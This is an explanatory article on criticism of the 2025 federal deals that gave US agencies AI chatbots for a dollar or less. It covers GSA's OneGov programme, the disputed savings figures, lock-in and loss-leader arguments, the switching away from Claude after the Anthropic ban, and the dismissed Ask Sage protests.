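# Criticism of the $1 AI deals between frontier labs and the US government

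## What did agencies get for a dollar, and what do they pay now?

In August and September 2025, four American AI companies offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for a dollar or less. The chatbots were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and Grok from Elon Musk's xAI. The price covered a whole agency for about a year or longer. By late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had switched to charging agencies for what they use, while Google and xAI still charged less than fifty cents. Government buyers presented the offers as a cheap trial of a new technology. Critics feared that agencies would come to depend on the products before the companies began charging full price. The deals also drew a legal protest.

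### How OneGov works

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from. On 5 August 2025 it announced that it was adding OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of approved suppliers and prices. The Schedule's ready-made terms spare agencies the months they would ordinarily spend negotiating their own, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). Through OneGov, a programme it began in April 2025, GSA also negotiates a common price with a software maker on behalf of the whole government. Agencies used to negotiate separately and often paid different amounts for the same product.

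Each agency still places its own order. It must get quotes and document its choice under the ordinary rules, according to *OneGov IT*, GSA's page for the programme's buyers. The order usually goes to a reseller, a company that holds the government contract and sells other firms' products through it. GSA had wanted OneGov to bypass resellers and deal directly with software makers, but Carahsoft, one of the largest government resellers, handled the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers. Lawrence Hale, a GSA official, explained in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* that getting a big software maker onto the Schedule "takes time". In November 2025, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first AI company to contract directly with GSA.

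Some officials disliked having GSA as an intermediary at all. Mike Horton, formerly acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, told FedScoop that a government-wide contract cannot specify what one agency needs from a supplier and makes it unclear who enforces the terms. Hale replied that GSA settles prices and terms while agencies work directly with suppliers on everything else, and OpenAI's head of government sales gave the same account. The problem Horton describes is probably small for an off-the-shelf chatbot, but it grows once an agency builds the product into its own systems.

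### The offers of 2025

When GSA announced the OpenAI offer, Josh Gruenbaum, then head of its buying arm, encouraged other American AI companies to "follow OpenAI's lead". Anthropic matched the price within a week, and Google and xAI then offered lower prices.

| Product | Announced | Price | Original term | What the price covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | 6 August 2025 | $1 per agency | One year | The chatbot for all staff, 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models, introductory training |
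| Anthropic: Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government | 12 August 2025 | $1 per agency | Up to one year | The chatbot for agencies in all three branches of government, technical support |
| Google: Gemini for Government | 21 August 2025 | $0.47 per agency | "Through 2026" | Gemini models, enterprise search, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM, ready-made AI agents |
| xAI: Grok | 25 September 2025 | $0.42 per agency | 18 months, to March 2027 | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, xAI engineers to help agencies set up |
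| Perplexity: Enterprise Pro for Government | November 2025 | $0.25 per agency | To March 2027 | AI search with cited answers |
| Microsoft: Copilot | 2025 | Free for the first year | Part of a 36-month agreement | Microsoft's AI assistant, alongside discounts on its other software |

Sources disagree on whether Anthropic's price was $1 per agency or $1 per user. The original price was per agency. GSA's 2025 announcement offered "Access for $1 Per Agency", and the reseller's terms, in Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, also priced Claude per organisation. By August 2026, however, GSA's OneGov page listed the offer at "$1 per User". It is unclear from the page whether the later wording was a mistake or a changed term. An agency with 10,000 staff would pay $1 under the first wording and $10,000 under the second, both far below the normal cost of such software.

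GSA first described Google's $0.47 offer as valid through 2026, but its OneGov page later listed a 12-month term expiring on 30 September 2026.

The dollar bought only part of what these companies sell. Carahsoft's terms for Claude covered only Haiku and Sonnet, Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, although GSA's announcement had promised access to "frontier models". Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov* sets 30 September 2026 as the end date for every order, so an agency that signed up in July 2026 got less than three months. OpenAI separately sold packs of credits for its advanced models, as well as training and support packages priced by the number of users. xAI's offer included what GSA called an "upgrade path" to subscriptions with higher usage limits, built to meet the standards of FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud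 services.

### How many people use the tools

GSA's take-up figures measure how many people have access. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, according to Government Executive's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026). Smeltzer said those orders had brought "availability" to about 3.4 million people. The buyers included the departments of Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Transportation and State.

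A single order at these prices covers everyone in an agency, so the 3.4 million presumably includes many people who have never opened the software. OpenAI's numbers have the same weakness. In August 2026 its spokesperson cited over one million "users" in federal, state and local government, but a month later OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) said that more than one million government employees "have access".

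Evidence of actual use is patchier. Jamison (2026) reported in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* that more than 70 per cent of staff at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, use large language models. But the agency has four AI tools, so this figure reveals little about the use of any one of them. By May 2026, only several thousand federal employees had used USAi, a platform that GSA opened in August 2025 so that agencies could try different companies' models.

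### The $1.4 billion claim

GSA claimed $1.1 billion in savings for the OneGov programme's first year in *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year*. By September 2026, it put the total at about $1.68 billion and attributed $1.4 billion of that to AI agreements that had widened access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee.

Neither announcement gives the price GSA used to calculate the saving, and the official price at the time of the first offer does not produce $400. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that ChatGPT Enterprise had been on the Schedule at $191 per user a year. Multiplying that by 3.5 million gives about $669 million, less than half the claimed saving. GSA may have counted more than one product per employee (two licences at $191 would make $382), used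 the higher prices that private companies pay, or included Microsoft's free Copilot.

The headcount is a bigger problem than the price, because a discount saves money only on things the buyer would otherwise have bought. If, for example, agencies would have bought one million ChatGPT licences at $191 each without the offers, the saving would be $191 million, however many other employees also received access. Those other employees may well have benefited, but giving them access did not reduce government spending.

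Nick Wakeman, a journalist who covers federal contracting, had questioned the savings in 2025, when OneGov had 13 agreements. In Washington Technology's *GSA’s OneGov deals hype billions in savings*, Wakeman distrusted the numbers partly because the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had overstated its own savings from cancelled contracts. GSA also qualified its announcements heavily, advertising discounts of "up to" some percentage, and some of Microsoft's discounts applied only to customers who already held one of its more expensive licences. Wakeman compared the totals to the ceilings on large federal contracts, which run to tens of billions of dollars and which agencies rarely reach. Wakeman also found it hard to believe that companies would give up billions in revenue, and assumed they had worked out how to turn the discounts into later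 sales.

Wakeman asked GSA for the contract numbers, which would have let him track spending under the agreements. He also filed a freedom of information request for copies of some of the agreements. GSA had not answered either request when he wrote.

The comparison with contract ceilings has held up well. GSA had advertised savings of up to $3.1 billion from the Microsoft agreement alone, but a year later its total for all OneGov agreements was $1.68 billion, and only about $280 million of that came from outside the AI deals. The point about lost revenue is less persuasive as Wakeman put it, since a company loses very little by giving away licences nobody would have bought. That is also a reason to doubt that the government saved so much. A GSA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW, in a statement Government Executive carried in May 2026, that the savings "are real, measurable results", but outsiders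 cannot repeat the measurement without a published method or the contracts themselves.

### What replaced the promotional prices

Officials never suggested that the $1 price would last. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he expected companies to base renewal prices on each agency's recorded usage and the companies' own costs, and to explain how they arrived at them. With weeks to go before the September 2026 deadline, GSA had announced no plan. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) found only a few details on Carahsoft's website. Gemini customers would have to renew at a price per user, and ChatGPT subscriptions would not renew automatically. In FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026), Smeltzer confirmed in August 2026 that prices would "eventually increase" and said some agencies had used the offers to negotiate their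 own contracts outside GSA.

OpenAI was the first to settle, in an agreement that it and GSA announced on 10 September 2026. Agencies pay half of OpenAI's usual price per token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI also waives its standard fee of $15 per user a month and requires no minimum purchase. The terms run from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028 and extend to state, local and tribal governments, a public workforce of about 23 million people.

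Anthropic took longer to replace its $1 offer, which had been due to end on 10 August 2026. GSA's page later showed 30 September, and Anthropic then extended the offer to the end of October. On 27 October GSA announced the replacement, a 40 per cent discount on tokens with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

Google has so far put off the change. It extended the $0.47 price from 30 September to 15 November, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports a second extension to 28 February 2027. The price list in GSA's *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the agency's current term for AI) showed all of these terms when GSA updated it on 25 November 2026. Grok at $0.42 and Perplexity at $0.25 remained on offer until March 2027.

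So an agency no longer knows in advance what ChatGPT or Claude will cost for the year. If its staff use tokens worth $1 million at the usual prices, it pays OpenAI $500,000 or Anthropic $600,000, where a year earlier it paid a dollar. The old Schedule price is a fairer comparison than the promotional one. At half price, an employee who uses less than $382 worth of ChatGPT tokens a year costs the agency less than the $191 licence did. Agencies where most people ask a chatbot only occasional questions could therefore pay less than they would have under the terms GSA negotiated before the dollar offers, but agencies that run AI agents on long tasks will pay much more.

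An agency cannot be sure in advance which kind it is. Wilkinson cited the research firm Gartner, which finds token costs hard to predict because suppliers do not make clear how they count and bill tokens, so the open accounting Barbaccia hoped for does not clearly exist yet. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that a few "power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly, and OpenAI has promised usage estimates and spending controls.

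A percentage discount also means that an agency's bill would rise if OpenAI raised its underlying token price. GSA describes the OpenAI agreement as more than two years of "stable, discounted pricing", but neither its announcement nor OpenAI's fixes that token price. A most-favoured-customer clause, which would entitle the government to the lowest price OpenAI gives anyone, would offer some protection. Reports of the deal have described such a clause, along with usage data for GSA and a checkpoint after one year, but GSA's announcement and price list don't mention any of these terms.

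## Were the prices loss leaders, and are agencies locked in?

Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, criticized the promotional prices in detail in a March 2026 paper. Tillipman argued that a nominal fee makes a purchase look exciting and low-risk because the significant costs come later, once the agency depends on the product and has less bargaining power.

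### Tillipman's argument

Section 3.501 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, covers "buying-in". A company buys in when it bids below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss later, either by raising the contract's price after winning it or by overcharging on follow-on contracts. The rule does not ban such bids, but its long-standing wording requires contracting officers to prevent the company from recovering its losses, and encourages them to get prices up front for as much of the programme as is practical. The government overhauled the regulation in 2025, but Tillipman still relied on the rule in 2026.

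The $1 price for a whole department surely doesn't cover the cost of running a chatbot for its staff. We can only infer whether the companies meant to recover the loss from the same agencies. OpenAI told FedScoop that the programme had helped agencies "plan for continued use", but any company wants that from a trial. Even if the intention were plain, the rule would have little force, because its safeguard for follow-on contracts applies where officials analyse the seller's costs, and officials buying commercial software normally just compare prices.

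Tillipman then compared the promotional prices with resellers' published prices and found that the gap can be substantial. For most of the offers, the renewal price was not public. An agency that rolled out a chatbot to all its staff in 2025 was therefore committing to a product without knowing what the second year would cost.

That matters because leaving is hard in practice, even though it is technically easy. Tillipman accepts that the deals may not tie an agency to one product the way older software did, since an employee can type the same question into another company's chatbot. But agencies come to depend on a product through the way staff work, as they store projects in it and arrange their work around it, and the agency loses some of its ability to do the work any other way. At a George Mason University webinar in the summer of 2026, Tillipman said that most people stay with what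 they have because switching is "such a pain", and that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account.

An agency therefore has the most bargaining power before it adopts the product, and exit rights it doesn't secure then are hard to negotiate later. Tillipman wants contracts to fix the price after the promotion ends, and wants agencies to run limited pilots and track how dependent they are becoming. GSA should require companies to publish their full terms, including those for renewal, as a condition of joining OneGov.

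A binding later price would probably help most, because it would turn a free year with unknown consequences into an ordinary discount on a longer purchase. But the market changes so fast that a 2027 price that looked fair when an agency signed in 2025 might be far too high by the time it applied. A cap on the later price would avoid that problem, because the agency could still negotiate a lower one.

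### When a free year pays for itself

A hypothetical example shows what the criticism depends on. An agency has 10,000 users, each of whom costs the vendor $120 a year to serve. A rival charges $240 per user per year for an equally good product, but switching would cost the agency $150 per user in retraining and rebuilt workflows. The vendor gives the first year away and charges for only one more year, and a dollar is worth the same in both years.

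The free year loses the vendor $1.2 million. In the second year the agency will stay as long as the vendor charges no more than $390, which is the rival's price plus the cost of moving. At that price the vendor makes $270 per user, or $2.7 million, and finishes $1.5 million ahead. Other assumptions give other results:

| Rival's price | Switching cost per user | Highest price in year two | Vendor's profit in year two | Vendor's result over both years |
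|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240 | $150 | $390 | $2.7 million | $1.5 million gain |
| $240 | None | $240 | $1.2 million | Breaks even |
| $120 | $150 | $270 | $1.5 million | $0.3 million gain |
| $120 | None | $120 | Nothing | $1.2 million loss |

Even with no switching cost, the vendor earns $1.2 million in the second year, enough to cover the free first year, and a third year would put it ahead. So a loss leader can be profitable without lock-in, provided that the trial wins a customer the vendor would not otherwise have had and that rivals charge more than cost. This plausibly describes OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, when both were new to most agencies. Even if the dollar price was a loss leader, then, agencies were not necessarily locked in. But if rivals sell at cost and customers can leave freely, the vendor never recovers its loss.

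In the first case, the agency pays $3.9 million over the two years, all of it in the second, whereas the rival would have charged $4.8 million. The agency saves $900,000 despite paying an inflated price at renewal. The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer explained in their 2007 survey of research on switching costs that companies compete for customers they expect to overcharge later, and that the early bargains can give those later profits back to customers. But they thought that switching costs more often weaken competition overall. The agency would also lose its saving if the vendor could charge $390 for a second paid year, because it would then have spent $7.8 million over three years, against $7.2 million with the rival.

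### Earlier warnings and the Microsoft precedent

On 22 July 2025, two weeks before OpenAI made the first $1 offer, senators wrote to GSA and the Department of Government Efficiency about AI.gov. The planned platform would reportedly include a chatbot and connections to several companies' models. In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office (2025) published, they asked whether any vendor had offered a "free trial" or promotional access, and what GSA had done to avoid long-term dependence on that vendor.

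Mike Horton, the former Transportation official, put the accusation more bluntly, telling FedScoop that the companies wanted agencies to build infrastructure and workflows around their products so that leaving would take too much time and effort when the price went from a dollar a year to "a million dollars a minute". In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) make a similar argument about private businesses. They expect subsidised prices to keep customers locked in even after the models become interchangeable, because the customers will depend on the applications they have integrated into their operations.

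The closest precedent is a security upgrade that Microsoft gave the government after a White House summit in 2021. ProPublica reconstructed the episode with the help of eight former Microsoft employees. The Biden administration had asked technology companies to help after a series of cyberattacks, and Microsoft offered agencies the security features of its G5 licence free for up to a year. Agencies had resisted buying the G5 for years because its retail price was nearly 60 per cent above that of the G3 licence many of them held.

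An earlier free trial of a single security tool had attracted fewer agencies than Microsoft hoped. This time the company also sent consultants to install the software and train staff, and its salespeople advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' products. When the free period ended, the Defense Department and many civilian agencies began to pay. Former salespeople said this had been the aim from the start, and that a Microsoft vice president had asked for forecasts of which customers would become paying ones.

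Microsoft replied that its only goal had been to meet an urgent government request, that nothing guaranteed later sales and that agencies were free to use other vendors. ProPublica later reported that antitrust investigators were looking at how Microsoft packaged Office with security and cloud services. In April 2026 ProPublica compared the episode with the AI deals and urged agencies to consider how their costs might rise sharply.

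The Microsoft case shows that a free offer can lead federal agencies into paid contracts on a large scale. But Microsoft was upgrading software that agencies already ran on every desk, and once they had cancelled the competing products, they had nothing to go back to. A chatbot that opens in a browser displaces much less, and an agency could accept offers from several AI companies at once. The cases are more alike when a vendor's engineers help build its model into an agency's own systems, which is what worried Horton.

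### The replies

Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, rejected the idea that the deals concealed the cost of integration. She told FedScoop that an agency that paid full price for a licence would still have to pay for any integration and maintenance it needed, and that a deal is good if the buyer gets something it needs for less than it was willing to pay. That is a sound answer to the complaint that free software is not really free, but it does not address Horton's objection that the money an agency spends on integration ties it to the product. A discount can influence which product the agency spends that money on.

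GSA defended the offers by saying it had deliberately kept them short. Lawrence Hale said the time limits lowered the barrier to entry and let agencies explore the technology at low risk, after which GSA would look at demand, performance and market conditions. A deadline forces a decision, but it does little for an agency that has not prepared an alternative.

Another reassurance was that Greg Barbaccia expected companies to base renewal prices on recorded usage. Openness about costs would help agencies spot an inflated price. But vendors can also use the usage records to see how heavily each agency relies on their product and judge how much the agency would pay to keep it.

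Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's buying arm, argued that the government loses leverage when agencies negotiate separately. Tillipman answered that the government had already lost its leverage because of the steep discounts. Both could be right, because a single large buyer gets better terms only if the seller believes the buyer might walk away.

The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for agencies, already asks them to include protections against lock-in when they buy AI, in an April 2025 memo known as M-25-22. Senator Warren's office (2025) welcomed the memo for this reason but pointed out that it exempts national security systems. Tillipman's proposals would mainly add public disclosure across the whole OneGov programme and a firm price for the period after the promotion.

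Having several vendors available is a more practical safeguard, and USAi, GSA's platform for trying different companies' models, makes it easier to switch between them. An agency on USAi can change models without teaching its staff a new product. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) that the platform also spares agencies months of security approvals and testing, which he called the "boring work".

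By May 2026 USAi had too few users to protect many people. Its price has since risen, like those of the products it was meant to keep in competition. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA began charging a platform fee plus the cost of usage in September 2026. GSA does not profit from its customers, but an agency that built its routines around a free USAi now faces an unplanned bill.

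### When agencies had to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after a dispute between the company and the Defense Department over military uses of Claude. GSA ended Anthropic's OneGov deal the same day and removed the company from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The order was an unplanned test of how easily agencies could leave a supplier.

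Reports differ on the deadline for agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* says most agencies had to stop immediately and only the Pentagon got six months, while Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026) says the whole government got six months. Several civilian agencies did not wait six months. The table draws mainly on FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

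| Agency | What it used Claude for | What it did after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding, by roughly 100 engineers | Moved them to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and tested Grok |
| State | StateChat, an internal chatbot for drafting, translation and summaries | Switched StateChat to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | A chatbot for all staff | Disabled Claude and directed staff to other chatbots |
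| Office of Personnel Management | An early trial for drafting and summaries | Stopped shortly after the announcement |
| NASA | A pilot chatbot at one centre and a planned one at another | Reviewed its systems, aiming to meet a six-month deadline |
| International Trade Administration | Planned automation of reports and analysis | Stopped |

Treasury's spokesman said the migration had "proceeded easily". State had designed StateChat to work with more than one model and was switching it within days, according to a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. HHS told its employees to use ChatGPT and Gemini instead. Other vendors were available, some also charging a dollar or less, which made switching much simpler than it would have been with only one supplier.

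The agencies' statements to FedScoop included no dollar figure for the work, but State lost some quality in the switch. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reported, citing an internal document, that the replacement model had information only up to May 2024. Defense One (2026) put that 13 months behind the Claude model. The department gave employees who used custom chatbots running on Claude until 6 March, a week after the order, to move to another tool.

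This is good evidence that one model can replace another quickly, at least for coding and office chat, but weaker evidence about the habits that concern Tillipman. HHS had given Claude to all its staff less than three months earlier, and the personnel office was still experimenting. StateChat ran through software from Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, so its switch is weak evidence about agencies that had adopted a vendor's own chatbot. Officials also had an obvious reason to say that obeying a presidential order had been easy. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* made the same distinction for the military, where changing a model on a classified network takes minutes but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

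Some dependence was also hard to see. FedScoop reviewed 2025 AI inventories from 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, almost certainly an undercount. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, used Claude to review possible cyberattacks through a product from Andesite AI, which accessed the model through Amazon's cloud. HHS told its technology chiefs to work out which of their systems relied on Anthropic before changing anything. An agency that has not done this in advance cannot know what leaving would cost, which supports Tillipman's call for tracking.

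On 26 March, a federal court in California temporarily blocked the order, and GSA restored Anthropic's place on the Schedule and returned its models to GSA's own chat tool (GSA, 2026). In August, a judge ruled that the government's actions had been unlawful, as FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported. The interruption lasted only four weeks and many staff had only recently received Claude, so it probably shows little about how hard the tool would be to give up after years of use.

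### What happened at renewal

OpenAI and Anthropic both renewed at large discounts to their usual token prices. If agencies had been locked in, the companies should have been able to charge them more than other customers. Horton's million dollars a minute did not happen. Still, a discount from a company's own list price does not show that the price is low, and neither company has to justify its list price to the agencies.

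Gemini is a better comparison because Google kept its price at 47 cents per agency after OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to charge per token. If the products were equally good and switching were easy, agencies would have little reason to keep paying for the other two. Those that stay must either prefer the product or find it hard to leave. Each agency's spending before and after the price change would show how many stayed, though finding out why would take more work.

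Charging by use also changes how dependence would cost an agency money. The vendor in the example had to raise its price to earn more, but a company that sells tokens earns more whenever staff find new uses for its product. Gartner and Forrester have warned that token bills are unpredictable, and the Gartner release that Wilkinson cited predicts that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. Agencies can, however, cap usage without changing supplier, a defence they lacked under the Microsoft deals.

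A cap will not help much if staff have come to rely on chatbots in general. Having several competing vendors protects an agency if one company raises its prices, but not if prices rise across the market or the agency's budget is cut. FedScoop suggested that employees who lose an approved tool might turn to unapproved ones, and cited a Thomson Reuters study in which 27 per cent of government professionals said they already used AI tools their organisation had not approved.

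HHS provides the most direct evidence of dependence on a particular product. In October 2026, with the $1 price about to end, the department planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition, according to *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (FedScoop, 2026). *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026) says the contract was meant to keep Claude running for the department's workforce. HHS called the services "vital" and wanted them for another six months, but contracting experts questioned the justification, FedScoop reported.

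In March the same department had switched Claude off and sent its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini. Its reliance on Claude may have grown by October, which would fit Tillipman's argument. HHS may also have used the word "vital" partly because procurement law requires an agency to justify buying without competition. Six months is a fairly common length for a contract that bridges a gap between suppliers, and a real competition afterwards would give HHS the chance to switch. If Anthropic wins it, HHS should be able to show that Claude was worth more than its rivals, not just that it was inconvenient to replace after 10 months of use.

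## Do the deals shut out smaller competitors?

Few small companies can afford to charge a dollar. If each user costs $120 a year to serve, as in the earlier example, a company with 100,000 government users would lose $12 million a year by matching the offers. It could wait for the promotional prices to end, but by then it might have lost its customers to a larger company's chatbot. A company whose product runs on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models also has to pay the lab for those models while the lab sells agencies its own chatbot for a dollar.

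### The Ask Sage protests

Ask Sage, a small business in Bentonville, Virginia, sells an AI platform to government and other regulated customers. In August 2025 it challenged the offers at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional agency that hears disputes over federal contracts. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, was a former chief software officer of the Air Force. He had a commercial interest in the challenge, since agencies could buy Ask Sage's products through the same Carahsoft contract as ChatGPT and Claude.

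Ask Sage protested the OpenAI and Anthropic offers on 15 August. A week later it protested Google's on the same basic grounds, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement*. The company wanted GSA to end the $1 deals immediately.

Ask Sage's most concrete allegation was about security. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes the company's claim that ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without federal security authorisation. Ask Sage also said that neither ChatGPT nor Claude met the rules for export-controlled military information or for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. Chaillan concluded that agencies could not use the products "in any meaningful way".

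He was right that OpenAI had not yet passed the FedRAMP review. FedScoop reported that ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government received authorisation only in early 2026, and only at the "Low" level. But HHS had already given ChatGPT to its staff in 2025, so at least one large department had found a use for it. The security claim is also hard to reconcile with Ask Sage's warning about lock-in, because agencies are unlikely to become dependent on a product they cannot use. Both could be true only if agencies used the chatbots for routine work and kept sensitive material out of them.

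Chaillan argued that procurement rules require the government to pay catalogue or market prices for commercial products. He accepted that GSA could negotiate volume discounts, but thought a dollar for unlimited licences went far beyond that. This argument looks weak, because pricing rules exist mainly to stop companies overcharging the government, and it would be odd to use them to make agencies pay more. The rule on buying-in fits the complaint better, though it does not ban low bids either.

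Chaillan also called the price misleading, because the dollar bought access to the chatbots' interfaces while agencies would still pay regular fees for secure versions of the models. He complained, as Tillipman later did, that nobody knew what the second year would cost. Ask Sage said the deals bypassed competition requirements and would hinder open competition in future. Finally, it objected that GSA had used a reseller, although OneGov was supposed to deal directly with manufacturers. That was true, but OneGov is a buying strategy, and departing from it does not obviously break any law.

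### Why GAO dismissed the case

GAO dismissed the protests over the OpenAI and Anthropic deals on 18 December 2025 without deciding whether any of the allegations were correct. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), on ChatGPT, gives almost word for word the same reasoning as the *Ask Sage, Inc* decision on Claude.

The outcome depended on how GSA had introduced the $1 price. GSA had added ChatGPT to Carahsoft's existing contract in June 2024 and Claude in July 2025. In August 2025 it only changed the price list. GAO reviews how agencies award contracts, but it generally doesn't review later changes to a contract, which it treats as "contract administration."

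GAO makes an exception for changes that take a contract beyond its original scope, because the agency should have opened the extra work to competition. Ask Sage invoked this exception after GSA asked GAO to dismiss the protest. GAO did not consider whether the exception applied, because only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract may raise it. Carahsoft held the contract, and Ask Sage was only its supplier. Ask Sage replied that it competed with OpenAI and Anthropic in the same sales channel. GAO acknowledged that the offers might hurt Ask Sage's sales, but ruled that lost sales do not give a supplier standing.

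So the companies most likely to lose business could not complain. Carahsoft could have, but it was selling the offers. A rival reseller might have had standing, but it would have needed to show that a lower price changed the scope of a contract that already included the product, which seems hard to prove.

In Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*, Chaillan accused the government of using "exploitative loopholes" to get around competition law. GAO was applying rules much older than OneGov, and there is no evidence that GSA went through Carahsoft to avoid a challenge. The effect is still troubling, because GSA can cut a price almost to zero on an existing contract and GAO will probably never examine how that affects competition. The December decisions did not cover the Google offer, and it is unclear what became of the protest against it.

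By then Ask Sage had found a buyer. BigBear.ai, which sells AI for national security, announced the purchase in November, while the protests were pending. GovConWire's *BigBear.ai Completes Ask Sage Acquisition* put the price at about $250 million in cash, and BigBear.ai's own statement, *BigBear.ai Finalizes $250M Acquisition of Ask Sage*, listed more than 100,000 Ask Sage users across 16,000 government teams. The price, up to about $2,500 per user, suggests that BigBear.ai did not expect free chatbots to destroy the business.

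The offers may still have hurt Ask Sage, since nobody knows how much it would have sold for without them. It also specialised in secure and defence work, where it said the $1 products were unusable. A small company selling an ordinary office chatbot would have had much less protection from the offers.

### What direct deals mean for resellers

Resellers also had reason to worry about OneGov. If GSA buys directly from software makers, it no longer needs a reseller to hold the contract and take a share of the sale. In June 2025, Lawrence Hale said GSA was trying to "flip" the relationship between manufacturers and resellers.

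Six months later Hale was more cautious, telling FedScoop that manufacturers lacked resellers' capabilities. He later said resellers and integrators would keep work such as installation, migration, training, help with compliance and supplying staff with security clearances. When the AI offers began, Carahsoft's Schedule contract already covered products from more than 300 companies, so GSA could change a price there without waiting for OpenAI or Anthropic to get their own contracts.

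Felipe Millon, OpenAI's head of government sales, said that most of the company's OneGov contracts still involved a reseller. At HHS, Carahsoft provided the contract and some support, while OpenAI trained the staff itself. This arrangement suggests that resellers that mainly handle paperwork are vulnerable, because they will have little to offer once a manufacturer has its own contract. Those that install software and train people may get more work as agencies adopt AI.

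A guest column in Water Online (2025), a trade publication for the water industry, predicted that OneGov would affect small and mid-sized companies most. So far there is little sign of this among resellers. One reseller executive told FedScoop that their company had seen no significant change, and described a OneGov deal as "like any other line item" on the Schedule.

### The smaller companies that got in

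GSA has since made agreements with AI companies other than the large labs. Perplexity's direct contract was the first, and GSA (2025) credited a FedRAMP pilot with speeding up the process. But Perplexity is a poor example of a small competitor. Investors had valued it in the billions of dollars, and it won its contract by charging even less than the labs.

CORAS, which sells decision-management software, is a better example of a smaller competitor. In July 2026 it agreed to offer agencies a discount on Gary, an AI agent that turns plain-language requests into finished work products (Washington Technology, *GSA strikes new OneGov deal with CORAS*, 2026). Laura Stanton of GSA said the agreement gave agencies a wider range of AI tools.

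In October 2026 GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, a Maryland company called (US)AI, which is separate from GSA's USAi platform. Konkel (2026) reports in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that the company will discount software licences and pilots until 30 September 2028.

These agreements weaken the claim that OneGov has no room for small companies, but they are less convincing as evidence that a small company can compete with ChatGPT. Carahsoft's sales page, *Leading America's Intelligent Computing Revolution*, describes what appears to be the same (US)AI as a supplier of automated risk and compliance tools, which an agency might well buy in addition to a general chatbot. GSA also took 18 months from the start of OneGov to sign a small business directly.

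GSA's selection criteria may be part of the reason. Its *End of Year OneGov Update* asked for products that were already "broadly used", with discounts at least as good as any others available. These criteria suit a buyer looking for bargains, but they favour companies that already have many customers. The update also asked for offers lasting until at least September 2027, which partly addresses Chaillan's complaint about one-year prices.

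### The HHS contract

HHS's plan to keep Claude under a no-bid contract is the clearest case of a department closing off competition after a $1 offer, and it affected large companies as well as small ones. In its notice of 19 October 2026, HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarisation, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls.

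Tillipman told FedScoop that these were fairly general chatbot services and that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. If switching had become too painful or expensive, she said, HHS had negotiated badly despite all the warnings. HHS's conduct also undercuts its claim. FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* says the department introduced ChatGPT a couple of months before Claude. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* reports that a March email to staff described the tools replacing Claude as "approved enterprise AI solutions".

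HHS could reply that it needed to continue a particular deployment, with its existing users and settings, and that only Anthropic could do that. But that reasoning would make almost any incumbent the only possible supplier.

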